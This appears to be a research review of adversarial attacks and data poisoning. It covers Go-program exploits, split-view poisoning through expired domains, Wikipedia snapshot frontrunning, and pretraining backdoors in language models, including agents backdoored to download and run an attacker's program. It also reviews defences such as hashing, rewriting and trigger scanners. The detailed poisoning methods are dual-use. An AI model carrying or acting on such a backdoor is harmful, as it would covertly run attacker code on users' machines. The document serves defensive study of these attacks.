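A full board has far too many positions for that. Rings vary in size, location, the stones inside them and the empty points around them, and these differences multiply. A person sees them all as one trick, and anyone who can defend against one version can almost certainly defend against the others. The networks seem to learn mainly the versions they have practised, so developers have to find many attacks and train against them, while an attacker only has to find one they missed.

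Even if repairs never remove every blind spot, they might make attacks require too much computation to be practical. Wang and colleagues considered this plausible in 2023 because their attacker improved more slowly against the repaired KataGo than against the original. But the following year, an attack on a network with much more of this repair training took only 293 extra GPU-days, although it built on the earlier attacker. This makes it seem less likely that repairs, at least on this scale, can make attacks impractical.

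Training against a varied population of opponents, as Tseng and colleagues suggest, might work better than self-play against a single copy, but the evidence from other games is discouraging so far. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several training methods in a two-player fighting game by freezing each trained player and training an opponent to exploit it. The exploiter learned to beat players from every method more than half the time. Human testers could also win fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks. These players were not superhuman, though, so their weaknesses are less surprising than KataGo's.

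There is less evidence about the newest Go programs. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024. In August 2026, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported that Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who had lost to the program AlphaGo, now considered the best programs beatable through deliberately foolish play, even with a nine-stone advantage. This resembles the ring attack, but he said it on a livestream, so it is weak evidence that the attack still works on current versions.

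## Web datasets that outsiders could rewrite

The SpamBayes attacker could poison the training data just by sending the victim mail. It is less obvious how an outsider could alter a research group's dataset of several hundred million pictures from the web. Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can change some of the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do it, neither of which requires breaking into any system.

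### Buying the addresses in a dataset

A large image dataset is usually a list of captions and the web addresses of the pictures they describe. Anyone who wants to train on it runs a program that fetches the pictures. LAION-5B has 5.86 billion entries. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), its makers took the links and captions from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the public web, and Stability AI trained the first versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a LAION dataset. Copyright, privacy and the cost of storing several hundred terabytes keep the makers of such lists from distributing the pictures.

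The list of picture addresses and captions stays the same after publication, but the pictures can change. If a domain's owner stops paying to renew it, anyone can register it and choose which picture each old address returns. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who made the dataset and the people who download it later see different pictures. The attacker can't change the captions, because they are part of the list.

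In May and August 2022, the team used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar was also offering it for sale. They left out domains held by speculators. The figures in the last two columns of the table are minimums.

| Dataset | Released | Pictures (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
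|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | not given |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 |
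| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

An attacker would start by buying cheap domains that host many pictures. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones can be vulnerable too. COYO-700M was released during the team's research, and $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it that same day. Some of its domains had expired during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting it.

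### Counting downloads without poisoning them

Buying a domain affects only people who download the pictures afterwards. To find out whether people were still downloading them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, three that hosted the most pictures and three chosen at random. Their server answered every request for a picture with "404 Not Found", which download programs treat as a dead link. Each domain's home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its previous owner.

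The server logged about 15 million requests a month, many of them from search engines and other crawlers. The team counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures that the team controlled, including some from each of the six domains. At least half of the visitor's requests to those domains also had to be for pictures on the dataset's list. Most of these visitors requested the pictures in the list's random order, so they were almost certainly working through it. The team counted more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned, and probably missed some, since a download spread over several internet addresses would not qualify.

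They also looked for signs that someone had already used the attack. In CC-3M, they found one domain with a new owner and changed pictures, but the new owner was a speculator showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 183 million pictures had changed within a year. They checked a few thousand of the domains involved and found nothing malicious, though a sample of that size could have missed a small attack.

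### How much poison an image-text model needs

People use these datasets to train models like CLIP, which turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers and learns to give matching pairs similar lists. For picture i in a batch, part of the loss is

−log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ)]

Here sᵢₖ is the similarity between picture i and caption k, and τ controls how much differences in similarity affect the loss. Training lowers the loss by bringing each picture closer to its own caption than to the others. To classify a new picture, the model compares it with phrases such as "a photo of an apple" and picks the closest.

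An attacker can make a model mistake a certain picture for an apple by pairing that picture with captions about apples in the training data. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) used this attack on three of the 3 million image-caption pairs in the CC-3M dataset (0.0001%), and it worked 40% of the time. They also poisoned 0.01% of the pairs to plant a backdoor meant to make the model misclassify any picture with a small patch in the corner, which worked about half the time.

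The shares in the table are at or above both rates, but Carlini and Terzis had chosen the captions as well as the pictures. Carlini and colleagues therefore tested whether an attacker could succeed using existing captions. They found 1,000 pictures in LAION-400M that were on buyable domains and had the word "apple" in their captions, and replaced them all with one unrelated picture in their own copy of the dataset. They did the same for nine other objects, keeping the total price of the domains under $1,000, and trained a model on the altered copy. The model misclassified six of the ten pictures as intended. In a second test, they used captions marked as unsafe to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter treat harmless pictures as indecent, which worked for nine out of ten. Each target required changing only 0.00025% of the dataset.

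This is good evidence that a buyer of expired domains could make a model misjudge a few chosen pictures, although each test had only ten targets. The evidence for a backdoor is weaker, because the team did not try to plant one. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested a backdoor that leaves captions unchanged and adds the patch only to pictures whose captions already name the target. It needed 0.07% of the data, which is more than the minimum share of LAION-400M that $1,000 would buy. At that rate it worked 95% of the time on one network design and 19% on another. However, they trained on only 2.3 million pairs, and the necessary share may differ in a larger dataset.

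### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

The second route works even if the attacker controls a page for only a few minutes. Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site and instead publishes snapshots of all its articles, which developers use as training data. Editors usually revert vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps whatever the page contained when the snapshot program reached it. An attacker who knows when the program will reach a page can edit the page just beforehand. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

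In 2022, Wikipedia made snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs ran in parallel, each working through its share of the articles in numerical order at a steady speed, and the whole process took nearly a day. An attacker could therefore predict when a program would reach article i:

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

The start time t₀ was public, and "prev" marks times from the previous snapshot. If the previous snapshot started at midnight and reached an article at 2 p.m., a new one that starts at 1 a.m. should reach that article at about 3 p.m.

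Wikipedia did not publish when it copied each article, but it did publish the time of every edit. An article must have been copied after the last edit its copy includes and before the first one it lacks. Since the copying programs worked through the articles in order, edits to neighbouring articles narrow this range further. Most of the team's predictions were within about 30 minutes of their best estimate of the true time.

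Carlini and colleagues combined these predictions with 18 months of records on how quickly editors reverted changes. About 32% of reverted edits had lasted more than an hour. They estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits, or about one in 15, would end up in a snapshot if the attacker edited every article once. They acknowledge that Wikipedia would limit or ban an account that tried to edit everything. The estimate also uses hindsight to choose the best moment to edit.

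Other assumptions make the estimate too low. When a snapshot's time was uncertain, the team used whichever end of the range was worse for the attacker. An attacker targeting a few articles could also restore an edit after someone reverts it. Many smaller Wikipedias are easier to attack because their snapshots are more predictable. The median estimate for other languages was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%.

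Carlini and colleagues note that poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia is far above the rates earlier attacks needed. Those attacks targeted image-text models, though, and most language models learn from much more than Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later collection of text. Poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would therefore affect about 0.1% of the Pile.

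### Is a lapsed domain a maintenance failure?

Neither route requires inside knowledge, since anyone can read the lists and the snapshot schedule. The download program can be up to date, and the attacker doesn't have to trick anyone into running it. An expired domain does require that its owner stopped paying for it while other people still relied on it. Criminals exploit the same lapse in ordinary attacks on websites. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes attackers who registered the old domain of an analytics service that had closed in 2014. More than 40 online shops were still loading code from that domain, and the attackers used it to steal credit card details.

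In that case, each shop could have removed a dead link from its own site. Responsibility for a dataset is more spread out. The former owner of a domain may never have known that a dataset included pictures from it, and the dataset's makers can't renew a stranger's domain. They could check their lists, but few people expect them to maintain a list for years after publishing it.

Reviewers for the security conference that published the work in 2024 objected that the attack succeeds only on datasets that lack standard protection against altered files. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked it. Both points seem fair. Split-view poisoning meets the claim's three conditions, but it exploits the way people distribute data, and software can block it. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes is a better example of a weakness in learning itself. The Wikipedia attack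 falls between the two. It doesn't rely on anything having lapsed, because the site lets strangers edit by design, but it also depends on how the data is collected.

### Hashes, and the pictures they discard

To stop split-view poisoning, a dataset's makers can publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. The download program recalculates the hash and discards the picture if the two hashes don't match.

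After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets added hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The team also gave img2dataset, the program that probably made most of the requests to their server, an option to check them. But people don't always check published hashes. FaceScrub and PubFig already had them, yet only one of each dataset's six most popular download scripts checked them. Three other datasets published after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

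Checking hashes also discards a lot of harmless data. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites routinely resize and recompress pictures, which changes their hashes just as replacing them would. LAION-400M's makers left checking optional because many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small changes, would keep more pictures, but an attacker could alter a poisoned picture until its hash matched.

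*What Gets Measured Gets Managed* suggests that websites block content from recently registered domains. A dataset's download program could similarly skip domains registered after the dataset came out, and it would still keep resized pictures. Huang and colleagues instead looked for poison in the trained model. Poisoned pictures tend to lie unusually far from their neighbours in the lists of numbers the model uses to represent them. Removing the 10% of pictures that stood out most reduced the success rate of most backdoors to below 1%, with little loss of accuracy. However, this method requires training one model on the poisoned data and then another on the remaining pictures.

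### Delaying the snapshot

Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order. If this took 24 hours, an attacker would have to keep an edit in place all day to be sure of success. Since editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, Carlini and colleagues estimate that random order would protect 89.5% of articles. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Neither method would stop edits that look correct to a person, and an attacker could still choose articles that few people watch.

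Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. It has since changed its snapshots, apparently for other reasons. In January 2026 it decided to publish them once a month and to introduce a new, more stable format, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in its public task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator. A reply to The Anome in *SQL metadata files problem* confirms that Wikimedia now makes the older database files on the 1st, so the date is still predictable.

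The new format may be harder to attack. A design note on Wikimedia Phabricator describes collecting recent edits from a live stream instead of working through the articles one by one, so the old formula may no longer predict when an attacker has to make an edit. The 6.5% estimate applies to the process used in 2022 and may be too high or too low for the new one.

### Current datasets

Image datasets are still mostly lists of web addresses. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after a researcher found links to child abuse images in it, and released a cleaned version in August 2024, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). DataComp CommonPool, designed as its successor, is also a list of addresses. *Theia* (2026) describes a program that downloads another such dataset, Incidents1M, checks that each file has arrived complete, and replaces dead links with others from the list.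 A complete picture from a domain's new owner would pass these checks.

Huang and colleagues could obtain only 2.3 million of CC-3M's pairs because so many addresses had expired. Some other addresses returned a picture saying that the image was no longer available, and the download program stored it with the original caption, which is accidental split-view poisoning. We can't infer from the expired addresses how much of the dataset an attacker could buy today, because dead links are often on domains that still have owners.

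They also found 798 pictures of similar birthday cakes with the same caption, about 0.03% of the dataset. A public model trained on the related Conceptual 12M dataset seemed to have learned these as a backdoor. When the team added a cake-like pattern to ordinary test pictures, the model gave the wrong answer 98.9% of the time. They had optimised the pattern against the model, so it may have worked partly as an ordinary adversarial example.

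### Why neither fix works for the open web

Language models learn mostly from crawls of the open web, where neither fix helps much. A hash can show that a page hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, but the page may already have been poisoned by then. A delay helps only if someone uses the time to remove bad edits, and nobody moderates the whole web. Legitimate pages also change so much that a large change isn't suspicious. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them.

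Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how easily an outsider could get text into a web crawl by posting comments. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. They replaced these comments with poison in their own copies of the pages and ran the copies through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. The program that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the remaining filters. Multiplying the three shares gives 0.13% of all crawled pages. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

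Earlier researchers had found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. Graf and colleagues calculate that, at a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get that many into the dataset. Most of those pages have no comments, so the attacker would need to post on only about 6,500. The real number could be higher, because the team posted nothing on live websites and many sites block automated comments. Companies may also filter their data differently from the makers of Dolma 3. Text in advertisements never reached the dataset, because Common Crawl saves pages before the advertisements load.

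In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance that covers both of Carlini and colleagues' attacks. In NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), the agencies call the attacks "viable threats" and recommend hashes, regular checks of listed pictures, and randomised or delayed snapshots. They advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data not to use it for now. The agencies say companies that build large general-purpose models should make every effort to filter out malicious data, but they consider it impractical to prescribe exactly how. The US cybersecurity agency's announcement, CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

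## Backdoors planted in language models through web text

A language model takes text and returns a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. A chatbot writes by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text that comes mostly from the web. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or operate a computer.

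Outsiders can get text into a web crawl, for instance by posting comments, but they rarely reach the post-training data, which companies usually select and check themselves. An attacker who plants a backdoor through web text therefore controls only a tiny part of an enormous dataset, and the backdoor has to survive post-training on clean data.

Many backdoor experiments give the attacker more control than they would have by planting text on the web. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish data poisoning, where the attacker supplies only training data, from model poisoning, where the attacker also controls training and hands over a finished model. Only experiments on data poisoning can show what an outsider could do.

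### How next-word training links a trigger to a behaviour

The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, as in the comment filter. For a text of T tokens, the average is

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Researchers often report e^L instead, which they call perplexity. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text has a perplexity of 20. Fluent writing has a much lower perplexity than gibberish.

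Suppose an attacker adds training documents that begin normally, then contain a trigger followed by random tokens. The model can't predict random tokens, so it minimizes its average loss on them by giving every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, that produces a loss of ln(200,000), or 12.2, per token. If the model instead gives 99.9% of the probability to 1,000 tokens that would make sense in normal writing and spreads the rest evenly, nearly every random token has a loss of 19.1. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the model towards producing gibberish after the trigger.

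Training on the clean text keeps the model writing normally when the trigger is absent. The model can lower its loss on both the clean and the poisoned text by learning a backdoor, meaning that it changes its output only after the trigger. The same process works if the trigger is followed by German or by a computer command.

A backdoor can use parts of the model that already do something similar. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters that had learned in pretraining to switch languages after a trigger. They looked for the attention heads involved, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Of the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger, three to six were also among the ten that mattered most for the normal choice of language.

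### Poisoning a fixed share of the data

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether poison from pretraining survives post-training. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison, and then turned the models into chatbots using clean data. Most of the poison was sample dialogues in formats other than the one the chatbots would use.

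They tried to plant four behaviours. For three of them, a trigger was supposed to make the chatbot write gibberish, repeat its private instructions, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was a preference for one product over another or a false belief, such as that California is larger than Texas.

Every attack except the one meant to make models comply with harmful requests measurably survived post-training. With the trigger present, some models answered up to 100% of prompts with gibberish. Without it, they wrote as fluently as clean models. The gibberish backdoor also survived when 0.001% of the training data was poisoned.

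An attacker who needs to supply 0.1% of a trillion-token dataset has to write a billion tokens. If attackers always needed a fixed share of the data, larger datasets would be better protected.

### 250 documents at four model sizes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and datasets grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice as much text. They tested each of these eight combinations of model and dataset size with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random starting points each time, for a total of 72 runs.

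Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered these documents through the training data. After training, they had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because at that point the text had visibly deteriorated.

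The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack did not succeed with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, a small share of the data (see table).

| Model's parameters | Training tokens | Share supplied by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
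| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack did not require more poisoned documents. The models also acquired the backdoor at similar points in training, after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different behaviour. They taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. The model needed more poisoned examples when many fell into the same batch, the group of examples used for one training step. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

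The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in post-training. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, a public model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

Planting a backdoor can take more than 250 poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant one in a 4-billion-parameter agent through post-training data. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a success rate of 90%, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 examples.

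### "Any" model, "permanently"

Press claims that 250 documents can "permanently" corrupt "any" language model go beyond this evidence. Souly and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, and leading models are far bigger. Lasnier and colleagues' study of a 24-billion-parameter model shows that pretraining can plant a backdoor in a somewhat larger model, but not that 250 documents would be enough.

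The word "permanently" conflicts with another of Souly and colleagues' tests. After planting the German backdoor, they trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the attack's success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had distributed the poison, but they compared only three arrangements and drew no general rule. They also did not put their 72 pretrained models through post-training, so the 250-document result applies to models not yet turned into chatbots.

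The planted behaviour was also fairly harmless. Zhang and colleagues even suggest that website owners could use it defensively, by putting the trigger on their pages to stop chatbots from using the text. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without post-training. They leave open whether more complicated behaviours need more documents.

### Agents that run an attacker's command

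In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor in command-line agents that they built. These agents are language models whose output a computer runs as commands. The backdoor made the agent download a program from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker can replace the program at any time, so a single memorised command lets them run whatever they like on the user's machine.

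The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data, first with examples of good answers, then with pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning that rewarded completing command-line tasks. The simulated attacker did not know the model's design or the format in which users would talk to it.

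Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned documents. Some were sample dialogues in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others looked like ordinary technical writing, such as change notes and forum answers, and stated the link between trigger and command as fact.

They also compared two triggers. One was a rare string that doesn't occur in normal text, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was a type of file path that would be common on one company's computers, so the attacker can wait for an employee to mention one.

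The table shows the results for plain statements after all post-training. The researchers let the agent try each request 32 times and counted the request as a success if at least one try contained the command. The table also gives the success rate of single tries.

| Model's parameters | File path, 32 tries | File path, one try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
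| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These are averages of three training runs, which sometimes differed widely. For the middle model with the file path, success in 32 tries ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Success rose with model size for both triggers, but nobody knows whether this continues in models hundreds of times larger.

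Counting 32 tries makes sense for an attacker who can reach many users and needs only one of them, but it hides differences between requests. If the attack on the largest model had a 50.9% chance per try on every request, at least one of 32 tries would practically always have succeeded. But all 32 failed on about 7% of requests, so some requests were much harder for the attacker than others.

Post-training made the backdoor more effective. With the file path, the success rate for the largest model rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after the first stage of post-training. Hu and colleagues explain that the model first had to learn the format in which an agent receives requests and gives commands. The later stages changed the success rate little.

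The poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. On requests without a trigger, they produced the command in at most 0.06% of tries, so an owner who didn't know the trigger would be unlikely to notice anything.

### Plain statements and sample dialogues

Plain statements worked much better than dialogues. In the largest model, dialogues achieved only 3.2% with the file path and 0.0% with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training on clean dialogues can overwrite a response the model learned from dialogues, but contains nothing to contradict a supposed fact it learned from plain statements.

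This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues planted a gibberish backdoor through dialogues and it survived post-training. The content of the later training may also matter. Safety training directly teaches a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, and practice with commands teaches an agent which commands to give, but neither teaches a model much about how to respond to a string that normally precedes gibberish.

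The gap between the two triggers is also hard to interpret. The requests with file paths asked the agent to set something up, which could plausibly involve downloading a program. The requests with the rare string were unrelated chores, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing. The tests without a trigger included no setup requests with another company's path, so the model may have been responding partly to setup requests in general.

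### How much text the agent attack needs

At a poison rate of 0.1%, the attacker supplied 100 million tokens in about half a million documents. Hu and colleagues then lowered the rate for the largest model, using plain statements and the rare string, and did one training run at each rate.

| Poison rate | Documents | Success in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
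| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

The slight rise in the last row is probably noise. The lowest rate, 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used. But the effect was far weaker. The command appeared for about 14 of 1,000 requests and in 0.07% of single tries.

When Hu and colleagues used 250 documents, the command did not appear after post-training in any of five runs. The comparison with Souly and colleagues' work isn't exact, because Hu and colleagues' documents were much shorter and contained only about 50,000 tokens in total. Still, an attacker can't assume that what works for gibberish will work for a command that has to survive post-training.

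It is also unclear whether the same number of documents has the same effect here on models of different sizes. With the rare string, 50,000 documents produced a success rate of 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest, each trained on a dataset suited to its size. Each figure comes from a single run, and three runs of the same experiment could differ by a factor of five, so chance may explain much of the difference.

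By Graf and colleagues' estimate for text planted in comments, an attacker would have to post about 65,000 comments to get 2,500 documents into a dataset, and about 13 million to get half a million documents in. A determined outsider might manage 65,000 comments, but 13 million would take a very large campaign. Hu and colleagues, like Souly and colleagues, added the poison to their own copies of the data and put nothing on the live web.

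The agent attack works only if the agent is allowed to run downloaded programs without anyone checking them, which a careful owner could forbid. It does not require an insider, a deceived user or outdated software.

### Why a number can matter for backdoors and a share for overall quality

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how poison affects a model's predictions on clean text. They trained five models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters at various poison rates. The poison was a trigger followed by gibberish or by French. They compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of an unpoisoned model of the same size:

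Δ(ε) = P_poisoned / P_clean − 1 ≈ C·εᵃ

Here ε is the poison rate, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. Both changed with the model's size and as training went on. Halving the poison rate halves the damage if a is 1, but if a is 0.5, the rate has to fall to a quarter of its original value to do the same. Either way, the damage depends on the share of poison, so adding clean data reduces it.

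The fitted values of a were generally not whole numbers, although simple theory predicts that a should be 2. Clean training ends near the parameters that minimize the loss on clean text. A little poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and near a smooth minimum the loss rises with the square of the distance moved. Halder and colleagues prove that a fractional value requires something less smooth, and show that it can arise when rare examples carry much of the information.

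The argument for this uses a simplified model in which each example affects only one parameter, and a poisoned example can pull that parameter away from its correct value by up to τ. If each parameter has only a few examples, one poisoned example can move it the full distance, because there is little clean data to outweigh it. A share of parameters proportional to ε then has an error of about τ² each, so the average error is about ετ². If each parameter has many examples, the clean ones dilute the poison, so each parameter moves by only about ετ and the average error is about ε²τ². When 1% of the examples are poisoned (ε = 0.01), the average error is about 100 times as large in the first case as in the second.

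Halder and colleagues do not apply this reasoning to backdoors, but it suggests why a fixed number of documents can be enough. Imagine that a model predicts what follows a phrase by averaging everything that followed it in training. If the phrase occurs in n_c clean documents and n_p poisoned ones, the poison has a weight of

n_p / (n_c + n_p)

If a phrase occurs in one clean document in a thousand, 250 poisoned documents containing it have a weight of 20% in a dataset of a million documents and 0.025% in a dataset of a billion. If the trigger never occurs in clean text, n_c is zero and the poison has a weight of 100% in both datasets. More clean text doesn't dilute the poison unless it contains the trigger. Rare words were easy to poison in SpamBayes for the same reason.

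A language model's overall quality is an average over all kinds of text, and in most of them clean examples counteract the poisoned ones, so the poisoned share of the training data matters.

Real language models learn in small steps rather than simply averaging, so one poisoned document is not enough to plant a backdoor. They also use the same parameters for many purposes, so clean training can weaken a backdoor even if the trigger never appears in the clean data, as happened in Souly and colleagues' test.

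The power law also suggests that a backdoor would be hard to notice, because the rates it needs would barely reduce the model's overall quality. However, Halder and colleagues used higher rates than most backdoor research, and they warn that the law may not hold at very low rates.

### Filtering and rewriting the training data

A filter has to be extremely good to stop an attack that needs only 250 documents. If it removes 99% of the poisoned documents, the attacker can plant 25,000 and 250 will still get through. Hu and colleagues add that plain statements are harder to filter than sample dialogues because they have no special format. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) concludes that poisoning can survive defences applied to the data.

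Another approach is to have one language model rewrite every training example before another model learns from it. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) looked up harmless texts similar to each example and showed them to the rewriting model as a guide. They tested this against five backdoor attacks on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often, on average, prompts containing a trigger produced a harmful answer.

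| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| Rewriting, guided by harmless texts | 30.7% |
| Rewriting without a guide | 40.2% |
| Replacing suspicious tokens while the model answers | 49.0% |
| Changing the training method to make the model's layers more consistent | 68.6% |
| Storing the parameters less precisely | 71.5% |

Guided rewriting did best on average and made the whole process, from rewriting to testing, 38.5% longer. Replacing suspicious tokens made it about seven times as long.

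Nearly a third of the attacks still succeeded. Halloran and Bhatt tested their method on small sets of post-training data, whereas rewriting pretraining data would mean generating about as much text as the whole dataset contains. The method also tries to remove harmful content, so it might keep a false but harmless-looking sentence in a change note, the kind of poison that worked best for Hu and colleagues.

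### Searching a trained model for triggers

A model with a backdoor has often memorised some of the poisoned text it was trained on. The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) uses this to look for triggers. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how they affect the model's output and attention heads. It needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor, but it doesn't work on proprietary models.

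According to a summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in most of six models whose backdoors made them write insecure code, which varies from case to case. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

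A trigger can be a general trait of the input rather than a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic idea on a backdoor that responds to people who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about a book title, would not have triggered it.

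Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for triggers in a model's parameters without running the model. The method can rank one of the trigger's tokens as the most suspicious in the vocabulary. However, an attacker who controls the training can arrange the parameters so that the method fails, and it found no trigger in 16 models altered this way. Someone who only posts text on the web lacks that control, but Khilar developed the method for models poisoned after pretraining.

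Finding a backdoor inside a model may be easier than removing it. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (*LLM Forensics*, 2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. They found many internal signals that reliably appeared with the trigger, but turning these off rarely stopped the change of language. Some signals in the data passed from one layer to the next did control the change.

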